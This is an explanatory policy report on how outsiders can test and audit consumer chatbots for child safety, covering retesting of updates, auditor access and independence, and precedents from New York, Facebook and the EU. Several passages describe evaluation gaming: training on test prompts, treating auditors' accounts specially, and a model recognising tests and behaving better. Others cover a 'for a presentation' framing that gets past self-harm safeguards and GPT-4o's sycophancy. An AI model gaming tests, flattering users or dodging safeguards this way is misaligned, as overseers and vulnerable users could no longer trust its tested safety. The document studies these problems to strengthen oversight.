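The filter edit is the easiest change to handle. Suppose the filter blocks replies that score above 0.80 for self-harm, and the operator wants to raise the limit to 0.82. A plan could allow any limit between 0.75 and 0.85, as long as the chatbot still passed one test on dangerous conversations and another on harmless conversations that the filter should not block.

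### When small edits add up

In a hypothetical case, an operator makes one such edit a month, and each edit raises the share of crisis referrals the chatbot misses by 0.2 percentage points, starting from 2%. No single edit looks material, and reliably detecting a rise from 2% to 2.2% would take about 80,000 conversations with each version. An operator that compared each version with the last could honestly report ten times in a row that it had found no increase. After those ten edits, the chatbot would be missing 4% of referrals, twice the initial share.

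Comparing the newest version with the one from ten months earlier would take only about 1,140 conversations with each. SB 1119 requires an audit when risk has "increased" but doesn't specify which earlier version to compare with. The FDA, by contrast, asks makers to compare a changed device with both the original and the most recent version. CERRE suggests that EU regulators consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it notes the extra burden.

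For chatbots, the best baseline would be the last version that an outsider tested. If an operator had to compare its current chatbot with that version every few months, small increases could not build up unnoticed between audits, and the operator could still make routine edits in the meantime.

### What operators would have to keep and publish

An operator can make that comparison only if it has kept the old version. SB 1119 requires operators to keep audit documents and, for at least three years, records of certain conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it. It doesn't require them to keep the version of the chatbot used in those conversations. An investigator could read what a chatbot wrote to a child but might have no way to test how often it would have written something similar.

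Retesting would be much easier if the law also required version identifiers. A useful identifier would cover every layer, not just the model, and the operator would store it with each reply. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) similarly advises organisations that build on another company's model to use a fixed version where possible and record which model answered each request. It also advises them to keep their prompts and scoring rules under version control, so that they don't mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

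A public change log would give the date of each change, the layer affected, the users who received it and the tests that the operator repeated. It could disclose that a self-harm filter had changed but omit the exact setting, which might help people evade the filter. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that an update reopens only the conclusions whose conditions it changes, and that the amount of retesting should depend on the stakes and on how opaque the change is. If the log showed that only the French-language filter had changed, a tester could concentrate on French conversations, but she would have to repeat all the tests if the operator announced only "improvements".

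Snapshots are easier to store than to run later. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, but to run it the operator must also preserve the filters, instructions and software around it, and find suitable computers. Old copies are also a security risk, since someone could steal them and they may contain flaws that the operator has since fixed. The operator could limit these problems by keeping snapshots offline, letting testers use them only through a controlled service, and deleting routine ones after a few years. It should test the chatbot's memory with invented user histories so that snapshots contain no real user's secrets.

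Testers also need notice before a chatbot changes. A week's warning would let them finish collecting replies from the old version, and access to a snapshot of that version would make the deadline less important.

Finally, testers need a fixed set of conversations to repeat on every version. But a company could train its chatbot on those conversations, so that it passes the test without becoming safer. The FDA recommends that makers of medical devices explain how they will keep test data separate from training data. Chatbot testers can keep part of their set secret, but the operator could find the prompts in its logs once they have been sent. Testers therefore have to replace some of the prompts each time.

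A tester can detect training to the test by running fresh prompts on both the new version and a snapshot of the old one. Suppose the old version failed 4% of the time on both the old prompts and the new ones. If the new version fails 1% of the time on the old prompts but still 4% on the new ones, the improvement hasn't carried over to the new prompts. Without the snapshot, the tester couldn't rule out that her new prompts were harder.

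### Urgent fixes

The most serious objection to testing before release is that it could delay urgent safety fixes. If OpenAI had needed to complete tests before correcting GPT-4o's system prompt or restoring the old version, people would have used the sycophantic version for longer.

SB 1119 has no exception for urgent fixes. If a new system prompt changes replies enough to help, it may also change performance "materially", and the operator would then have to do a risk assessment before releasing the prompt. Returning to an earlier version is less of a problem, because the operator could cite any assessment it did for that version.

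A better rule would let operators release an urgent fix at once if they logged it the same day and tested it within, say, two weeks. Some might label ordinary updates as urgent, so the permission should lapse if they don't produce the test results in time. The later test matters because a hurried fix can cause a different problem. An operator that tightens a filter after a death might cut off harmless conversations, as Meta AI's classifier did in the McGill tests, and block teenagers who are trying to ask for help.

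## What access and independence testers need

Even a well-timed retest proves little if the tester can't see the relevant part of the product or isn't free to publish what she finds. Few testers have both the access and the freedom to publish. Advocacy groups and universities can publish what they like but mostly work from ordinary accounts. Evaluators that a company invites in can see much more, but on terms the company has agreed to and can usually withdraw.

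### What each level of access adds

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, the ability to send messages to the real system, should be the minimum for any AI audit. Testing this way gives concrete evidence about the system and works whatever is inside it. Earlier that year, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors also need other kinds of access. White-box access, to the numbers inside the model, lets them attack it more effectively and study how it works. Access to documents, data and the company's own test results lets them examine how the company built the system.

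For a consumer chatbot, the documents and records often matter more than the model's internals, because filters, alerts and age checks are outside the model. For example, an operator might claim that it refers suicidal teenagers to a crisis line and alerts their parents. Each kind of access in the table lets testers check another part of that claim.

| Access | What the tester can now check |
|---|---|
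| Black-box access from ordinary accounts | The chatbot gave a referral in her own test conversations |
| Test accounts with confirmed teen settings | Accounts that the operator classes as teenage get the stricter protections |
| Hidden instructions | The operator doesn't tell the chatbot to keep distressed users talking |
| Filter logs | The software flagged a dangerous message and staff reviewed it |
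| Internal test results | The published score is typical of the operator's tests, not the best of many |
| Staff interviews | A bad test result can delay a release |
| Anonymised usage data | Real users in distress get referrals as often as the operator claims |

Confirmed test accounts would have settled the dispute over whether Common Sense Media's accounts had finished linking to a parent's account. But OpenAI would also have known which accounts to watch, so testers also need ordinary accounts.

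Seeing a chatbot's hidden instructions helps testers explain its replies. A tester might notice that a chatbot asks another question whenever a user says goodbye, but she can't tell from the replies whether the operator requested this. If she can see the instructions, she can look for such a request, remove it and run the conversation again.

Filter logs show where a protection failed. If a tester sends 100 messages that should each alert a parent and no alert arrives, the classifier may have missed all 100, or it may have flagged 95 that staff then set aside. The operator would need a better classifier in the first case and better staff training or more staff in the second.

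Giving testers an operator's internal test results protects against selective publication. If a chatbot fails in 2% of conversations and its operator runs ten tests of 300 conversations each, there is about an 80% chance that at least one test will show a failure rate of 1% or less. By publishing only that test, the operator could halve the chatbot's apparent failure rate without falsifying anything.

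Staff interviews matter because written procedures can differ from what people do. An interviewer could ask, for example, whether the experts who had doubts about OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o had any way to delay it.

Only usage data can show how often a measure fails among real users, and testers must sample it carefully. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, so a random sample would need about 600,000 messages to include 300 of them. Reviewing only the messages that the filter flagged takes less work but leaves out the ones it missed. If the filter misses 50 such messages in every million, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages will contain an average of 0.5 missed messages. A tester can find more of them by sampling heavily from messages that scored just below the filter's threshold, but she may still overlook those the filter rated as harmless.

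Removing names doesn't make these conversations anonymous, since someone who describes a family crisis in detail may be easy to identify. The operator could instead run the tester's scoring program on its own servers and return only the totals. Nobody outside the company then reads the messages, but the tester has to trust that the operator ran the program on the right data.

An operator doesn't have to grant these kinds of access in order. Anthropic, for example, publishes Claude's system prompt. White-box access is useful too, because the methods that estimate how often rare failures occur from far fewer samples, such as Angell and colleagues' method, use the model's internals.

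### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed current proposal. It would give auditors secure access to non-public information at companies that build the most capable models, and it grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Its cost estimates are loose, as the paper stresses.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
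|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions through the API, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Logs, incident records, records of decisions and staff interviews | Problems in areas she didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
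| 3, high | Several years | Everything, including model internals and continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, several audit teams and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It sets level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, it described level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as infeasible.

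A level 1 auditor could measure what a model's filters contribute by testing the same model with them on and then off, which the McGill researchers couldn't do for ChatGPT. But at this level she takes the company's statements largely at face value. To check whether staff review parental alerts, she would need the logs and interviews available at level 2.

The proposal fits consumer chatbots imperfectly. It leaves out companies that only build products on other companies' models, which would exclude many companion apps. It does include emotional dependence and facilitating self-harm among the risks to audit. But Brundage and colleagues found that the leading companies' safety policies cover these risks only in part, and that two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, don't cover them at all. An auditor would therefore have few written standards to hold a company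 to.

Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business if audits became common, but the paper openly discusses how auditing has failed elsewhere. It cites the collapse of Enron, whose auditors depended heavily on a few large clients, and the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer.

### When private material changed an outsider's view

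METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. These reviews are rare public examples of an outsider reading both what a company published and what it held back. They cover catastrophic risks, such as misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, but not harm to chatbot users.

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that catastrophic harm from misalignment was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because Anthropic's models weren't capable enough to do such harm rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".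 Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers had access to only one document, but it changed their view of a specific safeguard. An operator's public summary of its parental alerts could mislead readers in the same way if it left out the cases where no alert was sent.

METR found a subtler difference between the public and private reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public report put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was consistent with these figures but didn't show how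 close to two the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Evidence from outside a company's report can also support the company's conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted that conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

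In June 2026, METR (2026) used the API to test Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. From these black-box tests alone, it couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR thought the model was roughly in line with the existing trend, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported that reading.

### Testers without an invitation

Most of the chatbot tests the public has heard about were uninvited. Testers posed as 13-year-olds, pressed for forbidden answers or sent the same dangerous question hundreds of times. This looks like misuse to an operator's abuse team, and the operator's terms of service may well forbid it.

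*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, describes how such terms discourage research. A company can suspend a researcher's account, which she may need for other work. Companies often claim in their documents to support independent research without explaining which tests they allow. Many researchers hesitated to red-team OpenAI's models, although the company often enforced its policy loosely. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, threatened users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

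Losing an account is especially damaging for a tester who wants to compare versions. If the operator closes an account with three months of simulated history, the tester can't recreate it for the next update. A group that depends on a single company's product also has a reason to tone down its findings.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer two kinds of safe harbour, a promise of protection for people who follow agreed rules. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue over good-faith safety research, and a technical one is a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for that research. Testers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a study by blocking the tester's account.

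*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, also proposed a way to report flaws. Researchers would submit standardised reports, companies would run disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system would pass each report to everyone affected. Sharing reports matters because a prompt that defeats one chatbot often works on others. If a tester finds that claiming a question is "for a presentation" gets round one company's self-harm safeguards, its competitors should be told too.

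Such protection was still far from standard at the start of 2026. Brundage and colleagues wrote then that explicit disclosure policies were common in cybersecurity and that AI needed similar norms. Even without a law, companies can publish permission to test, name a contact for reports and promise not to retaliate. Testers should check that such a policy covers harmful replies as well as software bugs, and that it protects them from account suspensions as well as lawsuits.

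A company can waive only its own claims, so it can't promise that prosecutors will overlook a crime or that another person won't sue. This matters for tests of sexual roleplay with simulated minors, where the chatbot's reply might be illegal to possess in some countries. A safe harbour also shouldn't protect someone who merely claims to be a researcher while collecting instructions for self-harm. Brundage and colleagues would make protection conditional on responsible disclosure and let courts decide disputed cases afterwards.

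Invited auditors also face legal risks. A company could sue an auditor whose report damaged its sales or share price, and most auditors have far less money than the companies they examine. Some might therefore decline to audit the riskiest products.

### Who chooses, pays and can stop publication

Under a strict definition, a tester's independence depends on who chooses her, pays her, sets the scope, can stop her from publishing and can dismiss her. An operator with any of these powers can influence the result without altering the scores. People often use "independent" more loosely, for any tester who works for another organisation. The table gives the usual arrangement for four kinds of tester, though individual contracts differ.

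| | Advocacy group | Paid evaluator | University team | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | The group itself | The company | The researchers themselves | The government |
| Who pays | Donors, sometimes including industry | The company | The university and research funders | Taxpayers |
| Who sets the scope | The group | The company and evaluator, by contract | The researchers, subject to ethics review | The institute, within any access agreement |
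| Who can stop publication | The group's leaders | The company, if the contract allows | Usually nobody, though some funders can | The government, and the company if the agreement allows |
| Who can end the work | Funders; the company can close accounts | The company | Funders; the company can close accounts | Ministers; the company, if access is voluntary |

Advocacy groups and university teams are the least dependent on the operator, but they rarely have more access than an ordinary user. An advocacy group may also have its own reasons to want an alarming result. Government institutes sometimes get deeper access. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found problems before release, and developers then fixed them. But ministers can change an institute's priorities, and governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts.

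An evaluator paid by the operator is in the weakest position to criticise it. Her fee may not depend on what she finds, but she still hopes for another contract. A common benchmark in other fields is that a client supplying 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees threatens the auditor's independence. AI evaluators may find this limit hard to meet because they have so few potential clients. Operators could instead pay into a common fund, which a separate body would use to hire and assign auditors. California's SB 1119 has its own rules for auditors.

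METR's work for Anthropic shows how much the terms of a review matter. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording and methodology after its feedback but none of their conclusions. Under new terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team gets access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

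Anthropic soon used that power to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

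SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

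The point about authority is hard to rebut, because Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. METR therefore lacks two of the protections in the definition above. The effect of the social ties is harder to assess. METR has published several criticisms of Anthropic, so the ties presumably haven't made it compliant, but nobody can tell whether a more distant reviewer would have been harsher.

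Publishing the evidence means readers have to take less on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that if evaluators explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can identify the competent ones, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. She works on such evaluations at METR and accepts that capacity and trade secrets will always limit what can be published.

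Evaluators sometimes choose to hold back results. *Child AI Safety* (Mock and Parham, 2026) describes tests that the company Vals AI is developing to measure how chatbots treat teenagers in crisis. Because the subject is sensitive, Vals AI is sharing its detailed findings with policymakers first, and it also hopes to collaborate with the models' developers. It plans to publish more about its methods and results, but until it does, parents can't find out which chatbots did badly, and other researchers can't check the scoring.

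### How a test can be gamed

Besides replacing questions between rounds, a tester can ask the operator to agree in writing not to keep her prompts or train its chatbot on them. She can also include a canary, a unique string of text, in her test materials. If a later model can complete the string, it was probably trained on those materials. A canary is better at detecting carelessness than cheating, because a company that wanted to hide the training could delete the string first or write its own questions in the same style.

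Operators can also treat test accounts differently. They might apply stricter filters to accounts they supplied to an auditor, or send suspicious conversations from those accounts to staff more quickly. To check, a tester can run the same conversations from the supplied accounts and from ordinary ones that the operator doesn't know about. She needs as many conversations from each group as she would to compare two versions. A difference could come from a staged rollout or a different age estimate, so it wouldn't prove cheating on its own. Using the ordinary accounts may break the operator's terms, so even an invited auditor can need a safe harbour.

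A company can also influence an audit's results less obviously, by offering the auditor its best product. A company with several chatbots could invite an audit of its flagship assistant while a cheaper model answers users in its companion app. The audit could be accurate and still give a false impression of the company.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation of its risk report.

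### Proving which version was tested

Even an honest test has limited value if nobody can show that users got the same version as the tester. The simplest aid is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file in any way almost certainly produces a different code, and the code doesn't reveal what is in the file. If the tester records a hash of the model, instructions, filters and settings, she can later confirm that a saved copy is the version she tested. But the hash doesn't prove that the operator served that version to anyone.

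Secure hardware can help to close this gap:

1. The operator loads the audited files into a secure enclave, an isolated part of a chip that is designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs there.
2. The chip calculates a hash of what it has loaded and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer.
3. The tester, or an app on a user's phone, checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the audit report.

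An enclave can also hide the test questions from the company and the model from the tester. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia chips with software from OpenMined. By January 2026, they had used it only on small systems that weren't in public use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

This proof covers only what runs inside the enclave. If the router or the self-harm filter runs elsewhere, the operator can change it without affecting the hash. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope no one has found a way to break into the enclave. Since any edit produces a new hash, users would learn that the chatbot had changed but not whether it had become less safe.

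An operator can use a cryptographic proof to show which model wrote a reply, without needing a special chip or revealing the model's contents. It first publishes a hash-like commitment to the model, then produces a mathematical proof that the reply to a given message came from that model. Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the reply, so this isn't practical for every message in a large chatbot. The proof would also have to cover the instructions, the user's stored memories and the random choices the model made while writing.

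For now, a cheaper option is for an auditor with a snapshot to send the same prompts to it and to the public app, then check the replies for statistical differences with a test like that of Gao and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues include this kind of check at level 2. The prompts should cover the most important conversations, such as those about self-harm.

All these methods need checks from accounts that the operator can't identify, because an operator could prove that one server runs the audited version while other servers run something else. If 5% of users got a different version, and each check reliably revealed which version had replied, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding it. If only one user in 1,000 got it, the same chance would require about 3,000 checks.

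## The case for and against compulsory independent testing

Most of the access described so far depends on the company's consent, and some campaigners and lawmakers want the law to require it instead. Their argument has five premises:

1. Users can't judge for themselves how safe a chatbot is.
2. Companies have reasons to test too little, or to publish only their good results.
3. Outsiders can't make up for this on their own, because a company can refuse or withdraw access.
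4. Independent testing would produce reliable information if the law required it.
5. The benefits would exceed the costs.

Opponents of compulsory testing mostly dispute whether the tests would give reliable information and whether they would be worth the money. Few deny that chatbots can harm children.

### What users can judge

A parent can see that ChatGPT has an alert setting, but not how often the software misses a message that should trigger an alert. Trying it herself won't help much, because a measure that fails one time in 100 will probably work whenever she checks. She may also never see her child's chats.

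Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that good parental controls suit families' different needs much better than bans or sweeping restrictions do. The argument is strong for time limits, since parents know better than any auditor how long their child should spend on a chatbot, but weaker for alerts and self-harm filters. Parents who rely on those need to know whether they work, and Common Sense Media's testers discussed suicide from newly linked teen accounts without triggering an alert.

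People can also consult expert reviews, as they do for cars and medicines, but most chatbot reviewers can't count missed alerts either. The premise that users can't judge safety measures for themselves holds for measures they can't see working, including most of those meant for emergencies.

### Why companies might test too little

*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an article by the policy analyst Allie Maloney for Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that chatbot companies have strong incentives to keep people using their products. She cites leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first, in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention". She adds that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments. By one count, large AI companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

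Companies also have reasons to test. A death can bring lawsuits and bad publicity. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an April letter that four other business groups signed, describes internal risk assessments as a routine part of product development. OpenAI has even published some unflattering results, including that 9% of replies to hard suicide and self-harm cases fell short of its standard.

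But a company that tests thoroughly for its own use may prefer not to publish the results. The best evidence comes from New York City, which requires employers to publish annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The study suggests they did so because an employer that withheld its audit risked at most $547,500 a year in fines, while publishing a bad one could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

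Chatbot operators face a similar choice. A document showing that a filter misses a quarter of suicidal messages would help a bereaved family's lawyer. The Chamber's coalition opposes compulsory disclosure on these grounds, warning that if companies must publish their risk assessments, staff will be less candid for fear that the documents become "fodder for litigation".

Both sides agree that fear of lawsuits affects what companies write down and publish. Supporters of compulsory testing conclude that someone else should write the report. That would stop the company from choosing the wording, but a cautious company could still avoid creating embarrassing records before the auditor arrives. Auditors therefore need to run some tests of their own as well as read the company's results.

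### When access depends on an invitation

The evidence for the third premise is that companies control every kind of access beyond an ordinary account, and can close ordinary accounts too.

Defenders of voluntary access can reply that it sometimes gives testers more than a law would require. METR's team at Anthropic has access similar to an employee's, whereas SB 1119 doesn't require auditors to hold any new conversations with the chatbot. If the law set a minimum, some companies that now offer more access might offer only the minimum.

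Companies might do only the required minimum, but they would keep most of their reasons to do more, such as reassuring customers. The greater weakness of voluntary access is that careful companies are the most likely to offer it. Maloney notes that teenagers may gravitate towards chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. If the makers of those chatbots don't allow outside testing, outsiders will learn least about the products that most need it.

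### New York's audits of hiring software

Governments have tried similar rules on other technologies, which provides some evidence about whether compulsory testing would produce reliable information. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers must hire an independent auditor each year, post the results on their websites and tell applicants that they use the software.

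For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If the software selects 50% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.9. Under a rule of thumb from US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that the software may be discriminating. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to reach 0.8 or any other figure.

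For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers confirmed 18 reports and 13 notices. They couldn't say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only if the software largely replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" because, without an audit report, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has broken the law or was never covered.

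Chatbot laws can create the same problem. If an operator decides that an update isn't a substantial modification under SB 1119, an outsider who finds no new audit can't tell whether the operator was right.

The published audits also looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors told the researchers that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Employers with poor results may have kept them private. One employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8, but the researchers couldn't establish why.

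Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected 116 audits, which took them hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public archive. Some employers or auditors had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

They also found that missing information could change a result. Suppose software selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants don't state their sex, so the auditor leaves them out. If all 50 are women and the software rejects them, it selects 90 of 250 women, or 36%. The ratio is then 0.72, so the auditor's figure misleads readers even though the arithmetic is correct.

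The city did little to catch such problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to its hotline never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

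A complaint system would work even less well for chatbots. A job applicant at least knows she was rejected, but a parent whose alert never arrived doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed Facebook users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee made the full scale of the leak public in March 2018.

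In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and issued a new order that barred the outside assessor from relying primarily on statements by Facebook's management and required it to gather and test evidence independently. An assessor checking a chatbot operator this way would pull, for example, 200 parental alerts from the logs to see what happened to them, rather than just ask the operator whether its staff review every alert.

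The Facebook case is the clearest example of an outside assessment that gave false comfort. It shows that a company's controls can receive a favourable report despite a serious failure. It doesn't prove that such assessments are useless, since nobody knows what Facebook would have done without one.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The closest precedent for compulsory chatbot audits is the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, such as harm to minors, and act to reduce them. Each must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion on each duty can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to Google's (2025) response to its own audit. If an opinion isn't "positive", the auditor must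 recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them, according to the text of the law in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023).

Auditors have been willing to criticise the companies that pay them. In the first round, in 2024, 19 services published audits, and every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In 2025, 19 services received negative opinions, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one. These totals don't show how serious the problems were, because an auditor grades dozens of duties and one failure is enough for a negative conclusion.

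However, critical auditors don't always keep their clients. FTI Consulting was unusually critical of X, including on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), which presents the change as an alternative to carrying out FTI's recommendations. Companies change auditors for many reasons, but this case may still make other firms reluctant to criticize a large client they hope to keep.

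The platforms themselves also supplied some of the benchmarks that auditors used to measure compliance, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Suppose a law requires "reasonable measures" to protect distressed teenagers, and an operator defines this as displaying a hotline in its help pages. An honest auditor could confirm that the hotline is there and give a positive opinion, even if the chatbot never mentions it.

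Without common standards, audits are also hard to compare. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* examined how auditors of eight platforms assessed one narrow duty, to let users label their posts as paid advertising, and found that the reports varied significantly in how they documented compliance. Auditors would probably differ even more over whether a chatbot encourages emotional dependence, which is harder to check than an advertising label.

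Auditors have struggled with data as well. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the audits of 19 platforms and search engines and found significant challenges in how auditors verified the companies' transparency practices. Outsiders already doubt the figures that platforms publish about themselves, and audits are supposed to settle those doubts.

Even so, the public knows more than it did. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* called the first reports the most comprehensive independent analysis of large platforms so far. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the newest reports as still "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and its publisher built an AI search tool to help people read them. But unlike New York's audits, the reports exist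 for nearly every company the law covers, because the Commission decides which services are on the list.

It is less clear that the platforms have become safer. The civil liberties group Liberties compared the first two years of risk reports and found no meaningful change in how companies described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. The comparison covers one kind of risk and only the companies' own reports, so it is limited evidence about the audits.

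### Whether the EU audits cover ChatGPT

The DSA's audit duty doesn't yet apply to ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first generative AI service in this tier (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). Since the audits are annual, the public may have to wait until about the end of 2027 for the first one.

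It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the auditor will examine. The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations involve no search. For example, a teenager might tell ChatGPT that she wants to die without it running a search.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say that the decision to designate ChatGPT under the DSA doesn't appear to separate its functions. The Commission set a precedent for a narrow reading when it designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging. But the DSA requires companies to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for counting the chat function as one. They had argued for designating ChatGPT as a search engine three years earlier, so they may be inclined to read the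 law broadly.

Under the broad reading, the law would require an audit and also let vetted researchers request OpenAI's data to study serious risks, including those to minors and to mental well-being, and to judge whether the company's protections are adequate. That could give them usage data that no outside tester of ChatGPT has had. Under the narrow reading, ChatGPT could pass its audit without anyone examining how it responds to suicidal users.

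### What a chatbot law could do differently

In all three cases, the rules governing the auditor caused more trouble than the idea of an outside check. Lawmakers can write better rules for chatbot testing, but each improvement has a drawback.

| What went wrong | Possible rule for chatbots | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New York employers decided whether the law covered them | A regulator lists the chatbots that need a test | The regulator has to find small and foreign apps |
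| New York audits were hard to find, and some disappeared | Operators file dated reports in a public archive | Operators will want to redact more |
| Facebook's assessor gave a favourable report despite a serious leak | The tester runs conversations and samples logs herself | Longer and more expensive audits |
| Some platforms set their own DSA benchmarks | The regulator publishes the standard and a pass mark | Operators may train their chatbots to pass |
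| X replaced a critical auditor | A separate body assigns auditors | Operators lose the chance to choose one who knows their product |

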